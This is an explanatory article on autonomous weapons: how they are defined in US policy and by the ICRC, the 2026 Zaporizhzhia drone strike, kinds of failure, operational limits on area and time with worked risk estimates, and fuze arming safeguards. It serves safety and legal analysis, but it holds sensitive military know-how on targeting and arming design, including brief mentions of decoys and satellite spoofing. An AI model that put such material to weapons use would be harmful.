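# Operating limits, fail-safe design and human supervision of autonomous weapons

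## What an autonomous weapon is and how it can go wrong

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting means picking the particular object to attack, and engaging means using force against it. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. As Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, missiles that home on radar transmissions and systems that intercept incoming missiles have fitted the description for decades. Small, cheap drones with a camera and a computer that can recognise a truck or a fuel tank are newer. In either case, nobody has to pick the target at the moment of attack, so most of the weapon's safety depends on work that people finish before launch: describing the target, limiting the area and the time, testing the software, and training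 the crew.

### Unmanned and autonomous

An unmanned weapon has nobody aboard, but people may still pick its targets. Crewed and unmanned weapons can each be autonomous or not. The US F-15E fighter is not autonomous, because its crew of two choose what to attack. Most of the drones over Ukraine are not autonomous either, though they carry nobody. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides to attack. A crewed warship can carry an autonomous weapon, such as a defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them once the crew has switched it on. Russia's V2U drone, which Bondar and Mande call fully autonomous, has no crew and needs no pilot.

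### The American classes and their rivals

The best-known classification, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by the operator's part in choosing the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machinery is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected, though it may track targets, rank them and steer into them by itself. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the popular label "human in the loop", supervised ones to "human on the loop", and unsupervised ones to "human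 out of the loop".

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as one, but a model of tank does not. An operator who orders an attack on three particular tanks on a road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who orders an attack on any tank of that model in the valley is using an autonomous one, even if the hardware is identical. Some fire-and-forget missiles are borderline cases. A missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Its classification then depends as much on how people use it as on its design. The classification matters because autonomous weapons, outside a few exempt uses,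 need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

Other states and scholars define autonomous weapons differently, mostly because they want the definition to serve a different purpose. Lundgren and Wood contrast the "standard" view, which the United States shares with the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, with more "demanding" ones. The British defence ministry used to reserve the word autonomous for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, in a 2022 definition, require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and allow that it may also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test a weapon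 that reprograms itself in the field, so this definition settles the legal debate in advance by making the weapons unlawful. The objection is strong against self-reprogramming, which Taddeo and Blanchard leave optional, but weaker against changes of internal state, which happen in the computer of any guided missile.

The broad definition also has drawbacks. Its wording covers landmines, which the Pentagon keeps out of the directive only by a separate exclusion. The word "can" also seems to exclude a weapon as soon as it breaks, which is when rules about it matter most. The UN expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems in 2026 that largely follows the American one and adds that the engagement "results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the definition much, because debris from an intercepted missile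 can kill people too. In the Washington debate over how to revise the directive, Bondar and Mande want it to cover the software that assigns targets to drones, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The broad definition is more useful for questions of safety, because a crude weapon that selects its own targets can kill the wrong people just as a sophisticated one can.

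### How much autonomy is in use

Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. They say the V2U comes closest. Later in the paper they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". This may contradict their earlier claim, or they may mean that a drone can select and engage a target, and so meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, without doing everything else that end-to-end autonomy requires.

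On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which were transmitting radio signals. The Molniya wrecks that investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation in the minicomputer from the Zaporizhzhia strike, along with code that showed what kinds of target the software could recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the software then chose the final target, a propane tank. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The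 Insider, 2026) adds that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building and exploded before reaching the target. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

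Most of this account comes from one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, and reporters saw two wrecks, but the article does not show the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but weaker evidence of whether the weapon was autonomous or semi-autonomous. The drone could count as semi-autonomous if the operators chose one petrol station and the software only chose among its tanks, since those tanks could count as a specific target group, but it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across.

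As of late 2026, automatic homing on a target that a person has picked is ordinary, and Russia and Ukraine are running combat trials of weapons that use cameras and software to select targets. Until this year, according to Meduza, both armies used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target the operator had already chosen. Ukraine dates the Russian trials around Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, and its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, describes drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. It also cites reports from Ukrainian intelligence of drones and cruise missiles that can search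 for and choose their own targets.

### One engagement from launch to impact

An imaginary loitering munition, with invented figures, illustrates the sequence. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until it finds a target to strike. This one looks for mobile air-defence radars, which drive to a site, transmit for a while and move on. It flies at 50 metres per second to a search area 60 kilometres from the launch site, which takes 20 minutes. The area is a square 20 kilometres on a side, and the munition may search it for up to 90 minutes. A receiver picks up radar transmissions and a camera checks where they come from. The target profile, meaning the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, is the signal of one model of radar coming from a large truck with an antenna on top. The munition is autonomous under the American definition because the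 order covers a type of target rather than a particular group of targets.

An officer approves the area, the hours and the profile, and a crew activates the munition and launches it. The software starts searching when the munition enters the search area. Suppose that after 40 minutes the receiver picks up a matching signal and the munition turns towards it. At 3 kilometres the camera image also matches, and the software selects the truck. At 50 metres per second, the munition is now 60 seconds from impact. It arms its warhead and dives. It can still pull up until it is 250 metres from the truck, 5 seconds before impact, after which no order can prevent the hit.

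How late a person can change the outcome depends on the radio link. With a working link, an operator who sees the camera image has 55 seconds to call off the attack, minus the time the image takes to arrive and the command takes to return. The munition is operator-supervised if that leaves enough time for a person to act. Without a link, the last chance to change the outcome is at launch, up to 110 minutes before the munition selects a target. By then, a radar that was in an empty field when the officer approved the mission may be next to a clinic. Whether a decision made that early still counts as meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much control people must keep, is a separate question. A semi-autonomous version would circle until the operator picked a truck, and would not attack if the operator picked none.

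### Five kinds of failure

In the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended, and lists causes ranging from coding errors to decoys. These causes can be grouped into five kinds by what would have prevented them.

The simplest way an autonomous weapon can go wrong is malfunction, when a part or a line of code does not do what its designers specified. For example, a control fin might jam during the dive, causing the munition to land on a farmhouse beside the target radar.

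In a misidentification, the weapon attacks the wrong target even though none of its components has failed. For example, a weather service might mount a storm radar on a truck similar to the target's, and the munition attacks it because the signal and the outline both fit the target profile.

A weapon can also fail because people use it outside the conditions its makers intended. For example, engineers might test the munition over farmland in summer, and a commander with nothing else available might then launch it over a port city in January. Echoes from tower blocks would distort the receiver's bearings, and snow would blur the outlines of the trucks.

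An attack can also go wrong when the weapon works as designed but the operator misunderstands it. For example, an operator watching the dive might see a bus pull up next to the radar and press "hold" to cancel the attack, not knowing that on this model "hold" only delays it by thirty seconds.

An enemy can also interfere with the weapon. The radar's crew can put a cheap transmitter on the roof of a bus station to imitate the radar's signal, or someone can feed the munition false satellite positions so that it searches the wrong valley.

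These kinds of failure overlap, since a decoy works by causing a misidentification. But their remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish them. More reliable parts, for example, won't fix a confusing button. The frequency of enemy interference is also harder to estimate than that of malfunctions. Engineers can test a few thousand fins to estimate how often one jams, but a decoy that works may spread across the front within days. The cause of a real failure can be hard to identify. A drone that fails to clear a building, as at Zaporizhzhia, might have had a bad sensor, an untested route or a jammed receiver, and the crash alone does not show which.

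Any of the five can lead to an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The munition can also land in an empty field. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while the weapon still does its job. The directive sets no number for what is acceptable.

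### Hazards, mishaps and the Precepts Guide

Safety engineers already have terms for this. A mishap is a harmful event, such as an accidental death or the loss of equipment. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an online reference on systems engineering, uses the US military standard's definition of a hazard as any actual or possible condition that could cause an "unplanned event" of that sort. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. In the storm radar example, the radar's presence in the search area is a hazard from the moment of launch, even if the munition never comes near it. The loose target profile is the causal factor, and the strike is the mishap. Planners who know about the weather station can remove the hazard before a mishap occurs by excluding that corner from the search area.

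The word "unplanned" limits these terms to events that nobody intended. The drone's collision with the building in its path was such an event, so it is a matter for safety engineers. If Russian planners meant to set fire to a civilian petrol station, the law of war governs that choice of target.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which updated a 2007 guide, covers how to apply these ideas to weapons with nobody aboard. Its precepts are general safety objectives that leave the engineering solution open. Nine programmatic precepts are for the people who manage a weapons programme, one of which is that they should use programme reviews to address any departure from the precepts. Twelve operational precepts cover use; for instance, the operator should know throughout the mission when autonomous behaviours are running.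 Fifteen design precepts are for engineers. One is that autonomy should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined, but this precept alone does not settle whether a human can predefine a type of radar or only a particular target, such as one truck. All the precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from one if it records its engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves.

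The guide's writers worked from five example mishaps, which they list in no order of importance and do not present as complete:

- unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance
- inadvertent firing or release of weapons
- firing on unintended targets
- damage to the system from its own weapon
- collision of the vehicle

The list is slightly inconsistent, because degraded performance need not hurt anyone and so is not yet a mishap under the guide's own glossary. The distinction between inadvertent firing and firing on unintended targets is more useful. If the imaginary munition's warhead went off on the lorry to the launch site, that would be inadvertent firing. If the munition flew flawlessly but dived onto the weather service's storm radar, that would be firing on an unintended target. A better arming switch could prevent the explosion on the lorry but not the attack on the radar.

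## Setting the limits of target, place, time and conditions

The operational envelope of an autonomous weapon is the set of stated limits within which people may use it. All the limits must hold at once. A munition that finds the right radar an hour after its time has run out is outside its envelope, just as it would be if it had strayed into the next valley. For the imaginary radar-hunting munition, with a few more invented figures, an envelope might look like this:

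| Condition | Limit for this mission | Who mainly sets it | What the munition can check in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | One model of radar on a large truck | Designer writes it, commander chooses it | Whether the signal and image match |
| Area | A square 20 km on a side, minus the corner with the weather station | Commander | Its own position |
| Duration | 90 minutes of searching | Commander, within the limits of the fuel | The time |
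| Number of engagements | One | Designer, by fitting one warhead | Whether it has attacked |
| Weather and terrain | Open farmland, no snow | Designer and testers | Some of it, such as poor visibility |
| Civilians | None within 150 m of the target | Legal reviewer and commander | Very little |
| Communications | A working link when the search begins | Commander | Whether it is receiving a signal |

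### The comparison with self-driving cars

The idea is most developed for self-driving cars, where engineers call these limits an operational design domain. SAE International, a standards body, defines this as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, such as places, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. A company might keep its robotaxis to mapped streets in one city and take them off the road when it snows. SAE's levels of automation also set out what must happen when a car reaches the edge of its domain. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted, while a level 4 car must reach a safe condition without help.

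The closest American military counterpart is the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 principle that AI capabilities should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. But a weapon is harder to confine to tested conditions than a car is. A robotaxi company can drive the same streets for months with a safety driver on board, whereas an army cannot rehearse over enemy territory. An enemy also has good reason to deceive a weapon, for example by putting out decoys near an air-defence radar, while few people try to fool a robotaxi. Whether an object is a military target can also change within hours. A bus that takes soldiers to the front in the morning may be an ordinary bus by the afternoon, while a stop sign means the same thing all day.

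A more basic difference is that a car's domain mostly describes where its software works, while a weapon's envelope must also describe where its use is acceptable. The munition might recognise a radar truck perfectly well in a crowded market, where attacking it could be unacceptable.

### Who sets each limit

People set these limits at different times, often years apart. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the phases of a weapon's life that the UN expert group in Geneva drew up in 2018. During research and development, designers choose the sensors, the warhead and the kinds of target the software can recognise. During acquisition, testers find out where the weapon works, and a legal reviewer decides whether its expected uses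 would be lawful. During deployment, commanders write the procedures and plan the mission, including the target profile and the rules for using force. The use phase starts when somebody activates the weapon. After the attack, the users assess its effects to learn from them.

Each person must be able to tighten the limits they inherit but not loosen them. If designers tested a munition only over snowless farmland, the legal reviewer can forbid its use near villages, the commander can restrict it to one valley, and the operator can exclude part of that valley after seeing the morning's reconnaissance images. None of them can approve its use in a snowy port city, because it was not tested in those conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense similarly requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval.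 A modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The military services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

Legal review has a similar rule for changes. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) holds that a weapon needs another review if machine learning alters how it selects or engages targets.

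Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement in the earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use, because the law requires a judgement about a specific attack. The expert group's phases might suggest otherwise, but a designer cannot know what will be in a particular valley three years later. Operators also depend on the earlier stages, since even one who knows the valley well cannot retest the software in the time available.

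### The American clause on time and area

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 makes part of this a design requirement for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. How a munition should end an engagement in mid-air is a question of fail-safe design.

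The geographic area is a fairly recent addition. The U.S. Department of Defense's earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only a timeframe. It also called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons met the requirement, whereas the current text calls for "sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer wording more accurately reflects what testing can establish, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

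It is not obvious when an engagement begins. If it begins only when the software selects a target, then in the imaginary mission the clause covers the 60 seconds before impact and none of the search. The munition travels only 3 kilometres in that time, so a limit on geographic area would do little, and the drafters presumably meant to cover the search too. A bigger gap is that the clause requires the weapon only to stay within the limits its users intend, whatever those are. A commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province complies with it, provided the weapon stops at the end of the week and stays inside the province.

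### What the ICRC and SIPRI propose

The ICRC (2021) asked states to limit how commanders use autonomous weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed combining limits on the types of target (for instance, only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (for instance, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present). Users would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

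In the law of war, tanks, warships and military radars are "military by nature". The law also lets armies attack some other objects because of their location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying for a while and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Such objects can gain or lose their military status within hours. Tanks, warships and military radars seldom do, and they are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A weapon that targets the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks borrowed by soldiers may well attack the same kind of truck carrying fleeing families. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out the propane tank at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, even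 if an army was using the fuel.

The ICRC's case for the limit depends on when an attack begins. Some lawyers hold that it begins when the weapon detects or selects something. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On this view, the person who activates the weapon must judge in advance whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody can do that for an open-ended search, but someone might manage it for tanks in a small stretch of desert over the next half hour.

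Limiting the type of target does not remove every risk. A tank can park next to a school, and software that looks only for military radars can still mistake a storm radar for one. Earlier versions of the Geneva negotiating text included the "by nature" restriction, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore it. American policy does not go as far, though it too treats attacks on objects more leniently than attacks on people. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if their targets are materiel.

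The ICRC also argues that its limits mostly match what armies already do. By its account, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them. Mines are the main exception. This description fits a naval defence gun much better than it fits this year's combat trials over Ukraine, and the ICRC warns that loitering munitions and swarms are eroding these practices.

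At least one treaty sets a precedent for numerical limits on scale. As the ICRC notes, the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows a weapon that scatters smaller explosives only if it carries fewer than ten of them. Each explosive must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The ICRC's own proposals for autonomous weapons contain no such figures.

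Boulanin and colleagues give no figures either, but they explain more explicitly how the limits fit together. They group the limits by what people control. People can control the weapon's parameters, which include its target type, area, duration and explosive effects, and a mechanism that shuts it down if it leaves its bounds. They can control the environment, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up fences and warning signs on land. They can also supervise the weapon and step in. When one kind of control is weak, the others need to be stronger. In a town, where nobody can keep civilians out, the users would need tighter limits on area and time and somebody watching throughout.

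### How area and time change the odds

The expected number of false matches is the density of look-alikes times the area searched times the false-match rate, so it grows in proportion to the area. Suppose a cheaper version of the munition has only a camera, its search area contains 5 look-alikes per square kilometre, such as mobile cranes and drilling rigs, and its software wrongly accepts 0.1% of the look-alikes it inspects. If it searched all 400 square kilometres, it would pass 2,000 look-alikes, with 2 expected false matches. If it searched only 20 square kilometres, it would pass 100, with 0.1 expected false matches.

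The munition has one warhead, so the relevant risk is that the first object it strikes is the wrong one. Suppose there is exactly one real radar truck in the area, the software always recognises it, and the munition comes across the trucks in random order. If there were always two false matches in the area, the munition would reach the real truck first one time in three. But two is only the average, and about 14% of the time there would be none, while sometimes there would be four or five. Averaged over these cases, the probability that the first strike is wrong is $1-(1-e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$, where λ is the expected number of false matches.

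| | 400 km² | 20 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes inspected in a full search | 2,000 | 100 |
| Expected false matches | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of striking the wrong object first, with one real target present | 57% | 5% |
| Chance of striking a wrong object, with no real target present | 86% | 10% |

So a munition whose software correctly rejects 99.9% of look-alikes would still be more likely than not to hit the wrong truck in the larger area. The bottom row covers the case where the radar has driven away since the last sighting, which is worse because the munition keeps looking until it finds a match or has searched the whole area. A drone with plenty of missiles would do even more harm in the larger area, attacking two wrong objects on average, so the envelope should also limit the number of engagements.

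A smaller area helps much less if the commander picks it at random. If the radar is equally likely to be anywhere in the 400 square kilometres, a randomly chosen 20-square-kilometre box has only a 5% chance of containing it. Most missions would then end without a strike, which is an improvement, but about two in three of the strikes that did happen would hit the wrong object. Good information about the target's location makes the first strike trustworthy, and a tight area limit forces the commander to have some.

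Time matters because new objects arrive. If the munition's camera covers a strip 1.5 kilometres wide, it can search 4.5 square kilometres a minute, covering the large square in about 90 minutes or the small one in under 5. If a road brings two new look-alikes into the small area every minute, a single pass would meet about 9 newcomers, which would barely change the chance of a false match. A munition that circled there for 90 minutes would meet about 180, raising the expected number of false matches from 0.1 to 0.28 and the chance of at least one from 10% to 24%. Small areas are particularly prone to this because they have more boundary for their size and traffic replaces their contents faster. A tight area limit therefore loses much of its value without a tight time limit.

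The figures are invented, and the assumption that each look-alike brings one independent 0.1% risk is optimistic. If the munition circles back over the same crane from a new angle, it may have another chance to misidentify it. Snow could also raise the false-match rate to 1%, which would cancel the benefit of a tenfold cut in the area. Weather limits are meant to keep the weapon in conditions where the tested error rate still applies. A false-match rate measured on ordinary cranes is also of little use for predicting how often the weapon would mistake an enemy's purpose-built decoys for targets.

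### Limits that a weapon cannot check

A munition can compare the time with a deadline and its position with a boundary. Simple monitoring software can enforce both limits even if the rest of the program is hard to predict. The time limit is more reliable, because an enemy can falsify satellite signals so that the munition appears to be inside the boundary when it is not. The munition can also detect the loss of its communications link.

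The munition cannot check that no civilians are nearby. A camera may pick out people in an open field but not patients inside a house that has become a clinic. The munition also cannot check that the commander would still want the attack. Since launch, friendly troops may have captured the radar, its crew may have surrendered, or a ceasefire may have started. Planners can convert some of these conditions into ones that the munition can check. For example, Boulanin and colleagues mention marking schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, so that the munition can check a location instead of having to detect civilians. The list depends on an accurate map and would miss a clinic that had just opened.

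A serious objection to this approach is that a weapon cannot enforce the limits that matter most. A strike is acceptable because the target is military and the harm to civilians would not be excessive, not because it happens at 10:29 rather than 10:31. The munition cannot verify either condition. Boulanin and colleagues largely accept this objection. Because most fighting is so changeable, they find it difficult to see how controls on a weapon's parameters alone could be enough to comply with the law. The ICRC adds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself discharge the user's duty to take all feasible precautions. The law may require the user to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if that choice is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

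Tight limits on area and time can stand in for conditions that the weapon cannot check. The officer who approves the mission knows something about the area at that moment, and this knowledge is more likely to stay true if the area is small and the time is short. Suppose that in thinly populated farmland, an event that would have changed the officer's mind, such as a convoy of refugees stopping for the night, happens about once an hour per 1,000 square kilometres. If the mission covers 400 square kilometres and up to 110 minutes pass between launch and the end of the search, the chance of at least one such event is about 52%. If it covers 20 square kilometres, with 20 minutes of flight and under 5 of searching, the chance is about 0.8%. A smaller area also makes it practical for analysts with recent images to check each truck beforehand, because there might be 100 to look at instead of 2,000.

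I think the reply succeeds for some missions, but it depends on more than the limits themselves. The risk has to be counted from when somebody last looked at the area, which may be well before launch. If the pictures were already six hours old, the 0.8% would become 12%. Limits on time also don't protect a clinic that was there all along without the officer knowing, which is in just as much danger from a five-minute search as from a longer one. In a town, such events might be a hundred times as frequent, which would push the risk for even the small area above 50%. That supports the ICRC's wish to limit the situations of use as well as the area and the time.

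Better technology may narrow the gap. At the 2019 workshop behind the study by Boulanin and colleagues, one group of experts expected more sophisticated weapons to need less control from their users, while another held that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Better cameras could help a munition detect people near its target, but they could not detect a ceasefire. If the munition had a working communications link, the commander could require it to receive new permission every ten minutes, and it could use a clock to check whether the commander's last permission was still valid. However, an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link, and one of the main reasons to give a weapon autonomy is to let it operate despite jamming.

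Tight limits reduce the military usefulness of some weapons much more than others. They have little effect on a ship's defensive gun, which protects a known patch of sky for the few seconds it takes to stop a missile. They have a much larger effect on a munition that searches for mobile radars. A truck carrying a radar at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a 20-square-kilometre box in under 7 minutes, and the munition takes 20 minutes to get there, so a limit that tight would work only if the commander knew where the truck was and that it was staying put. A commander who knew this could often order an attack on that particular truck, for which a semi-autonomous weapon would be enough.

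## Preventing a weapon from arming or firing by mistake

An operational envelope limits what a weapon may attack once somebody has decided to use it, but it does not prevent accidents such as a warhead exploding in its crate or a missile launching while the crew is still fuelling the aircraft. Engineers have worked on preventing such accidents since at least the First World War, and most of their safeguards also apply to autonomous weapons.

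### Arming and firing

A warhead is armed and then fired before it explodes on purpose. Arming removes the barriers between the trigger and the main charge, and firing activates the trigger. On a drone that carries missiles, firing also includes releasing the missile. In a munition, the fuze handles both arming and firing. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) defines a fuze as a device "designed to control the initiation of a main charge".

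In a typical fuze, a small, sensitive charge sets off a larger, less sensitive one, which sets off the warhead. Many designs put a solid barrier between the two charges. If a fire on a lorry carrying the weapon sets off the small charge, the barrier keeps the explosion from spreading. The slide presentation *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* explains that, under the current US standard, such a fuze counts as armed once the barrier is in a position where it can no longer stop the explosion from spreading.

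Once a weapon is armed, a single fault, such as a stray current or a software error, can set it off. The U.S. Department of Defense's Precepts Guide therefore recommends loading or energising weapons "as late as possible in the operational sequence". Suppose the imaginary radar-hunting munition spends 20 minutes flying, 40 searching and one diving. If it armed at launch, a stray firing signal could set it off at any point in those 61 minutes. Arming it at the start of the dive cuts this to one minute, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 60 if stray signals are equally likely at any time.

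Keeping the power disconnected has a similar effect, because a short circuit cannot fire a weapon whose firing circuit has no electricity. In another example from the guide, a defensive weapon's radar picks up a false target, but the weapon does not fire if the crew has not yet connected the power.

These protections work only if people leave them in place. In July 1967, a Zuni rocket fired by accident from an aircraft on the carrier USS Forrestal, hit another aircraft and started a fuel fire. A bomb exploded 90 seconds later, and 134 people died. Gabriel Soto, an engineer at the Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, explains that two teams had each bypassed a safety device, thinking that the other device would still prevent an accident. The Navy responded to this and two other carrier fires with a broad ordnance safety programme.

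### Two signs of a real launch

According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024), fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly had one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to exploding unintentionally. Fuzes of the Second World War introduced a requirement for two independent "environments", which are physical conditions produced by a launch. An artillery shell, for example, is pushed violently in the gun barrel and then spins rapidly, so one lock in the fuze can respond to the push and another to the spin. Dropping the shell might briefly imitate the push, but it would not make the shell spin.

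MIL-STD-1316, the US military's standard for fuze safety, makes this principle a requirement. The current version, Revision F, dates from 2017, and Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that work on Revision G has started. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) described the rules planned for Revision F. Under these rules, a fuze may arm only through a sequence of actions that begins when it senses conditions during and after launch. At least two of its safety features must be independent, and other processes in the munition should have no part in controlling them. Designers should also prefer energy generated by the launch to energy stored beforehand. For example, a fuze powered by acceleration in the gun barrel has no power while in storage.

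Redington lists the highest failure rates that the standard accepts for launched munitions:

| Before this point | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

A munition reaches safe separation when it is far enough from the launcher that an explosion would pose an acceptable risk to the people and equipment there. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, since superseded, sets its strictest limit for the period between manufacture and the intentional start of the arming sequence, when no more than one fuze in a million may fail. A fuze may spend twenty years of that period in depots, lorries and ships.

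Testing alone cannot practically confirm such a rate, because about three million fuzes would have to pass without a failure to support it with 95% confidence. Engineers instead calculate the rate with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident. They multiply the probabilities of two independent faults if both must occur, or roughly add them if either is enough and the probabilities are small. Redington cautions that the result is only as good as the assumptions, and that an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion "misses the point".

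In this method, analysts can assume that a software-controlled trigger fails every time, and then check whether the rest of the fuze still meets the limit. If the software always sends a false signal to fire, but the mechanical locks let it through only once in a million times, the combined rate is 1 × 1/1,000,000, which is acceptable. A fuze can therefore be safe before launch even if nobody can predict what its software will do.

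### Small drones and the pressure to arm them quickly

Launch-sensing locks suit shells and missiles better than they suit small drones. A quadcopter takes off gently, and a soldier running with it in a rucksack may shake it harder than take-off does. Because the physical signs of launch are weaker, designers have to rely more on the operator's commands. The drone may also return with its warhead unused, so someone has to be able to make it safe again.

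Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a recent US guideline, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes, including those on armed drones that troops may need to recover. A related NATO standard was due for ratification in September 2026.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones and calls for faster, more standardised "safe weaponization". The boards need not approve these requests, so the deadline does not by itself relax any limit on failure rates. But with less time, a board may have to choose between rejecting a design and accepting a less thorough analysis.

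The same memorandum calls for troops at the front to be able to assemble drones from commercial parts, with swappable payloads and software. This could be a bigger challenge than the deadline. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) describes the Army's board, which has seven voting members and reviews new fuzes and changes that affect the safety of existing ones. The board could hardly review every combination that a unit puts together in a workshop. Ostar-Exel and Picinic mention discussions about modular payloads that would work on any platform. A board could approve such a payload once if its safety did not depend on the drone carrying it.

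### Two messages in the right order

For weapons that take commands, the Precepts Guide recommends something similar to the two locks in a shell. A weapon should fire only after it has received at least two independent, unique and validated messages, one to arm and one to fire. It should act on them only if they arrive in the right order. Each message should result from a separate action, so that an operator who leans on a switch cannot produce both. Both messages should not originate within the launching platform.

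The U.S. Department of Defense adds several rules about which commands count:

- Each weapon should have its own identifier and respond only to arming and firing commands that contain it. Otherwise an operator with five munitions on one screen might arm all of them while trying to arm the second.
- The machine should accept commands only from whoever is authorised to control it at that moment, and only if they are valid in its current mode. It should reject and report a command to fire during maintenance, then do nothing or return to a preset safe condition.
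- Mechanical stops or software should keep it from firing into its own structure or at friendly machines. Some of these no-fire zones have to move. In one of the guide's examples, a defensive weapon opens fire just after the launch of another friendly weapon, and the two collide.

Artificial intelligence must not be able to bypass the arming safeguards. The imaginary munition's target-recognition software could mistake a parked lorry for an enemy radar while the munition is still in its box, but this would not release a lock that opens only under the forces of a launch. Keeping learned software separate from safety functions is also a problem in software design more broadly.

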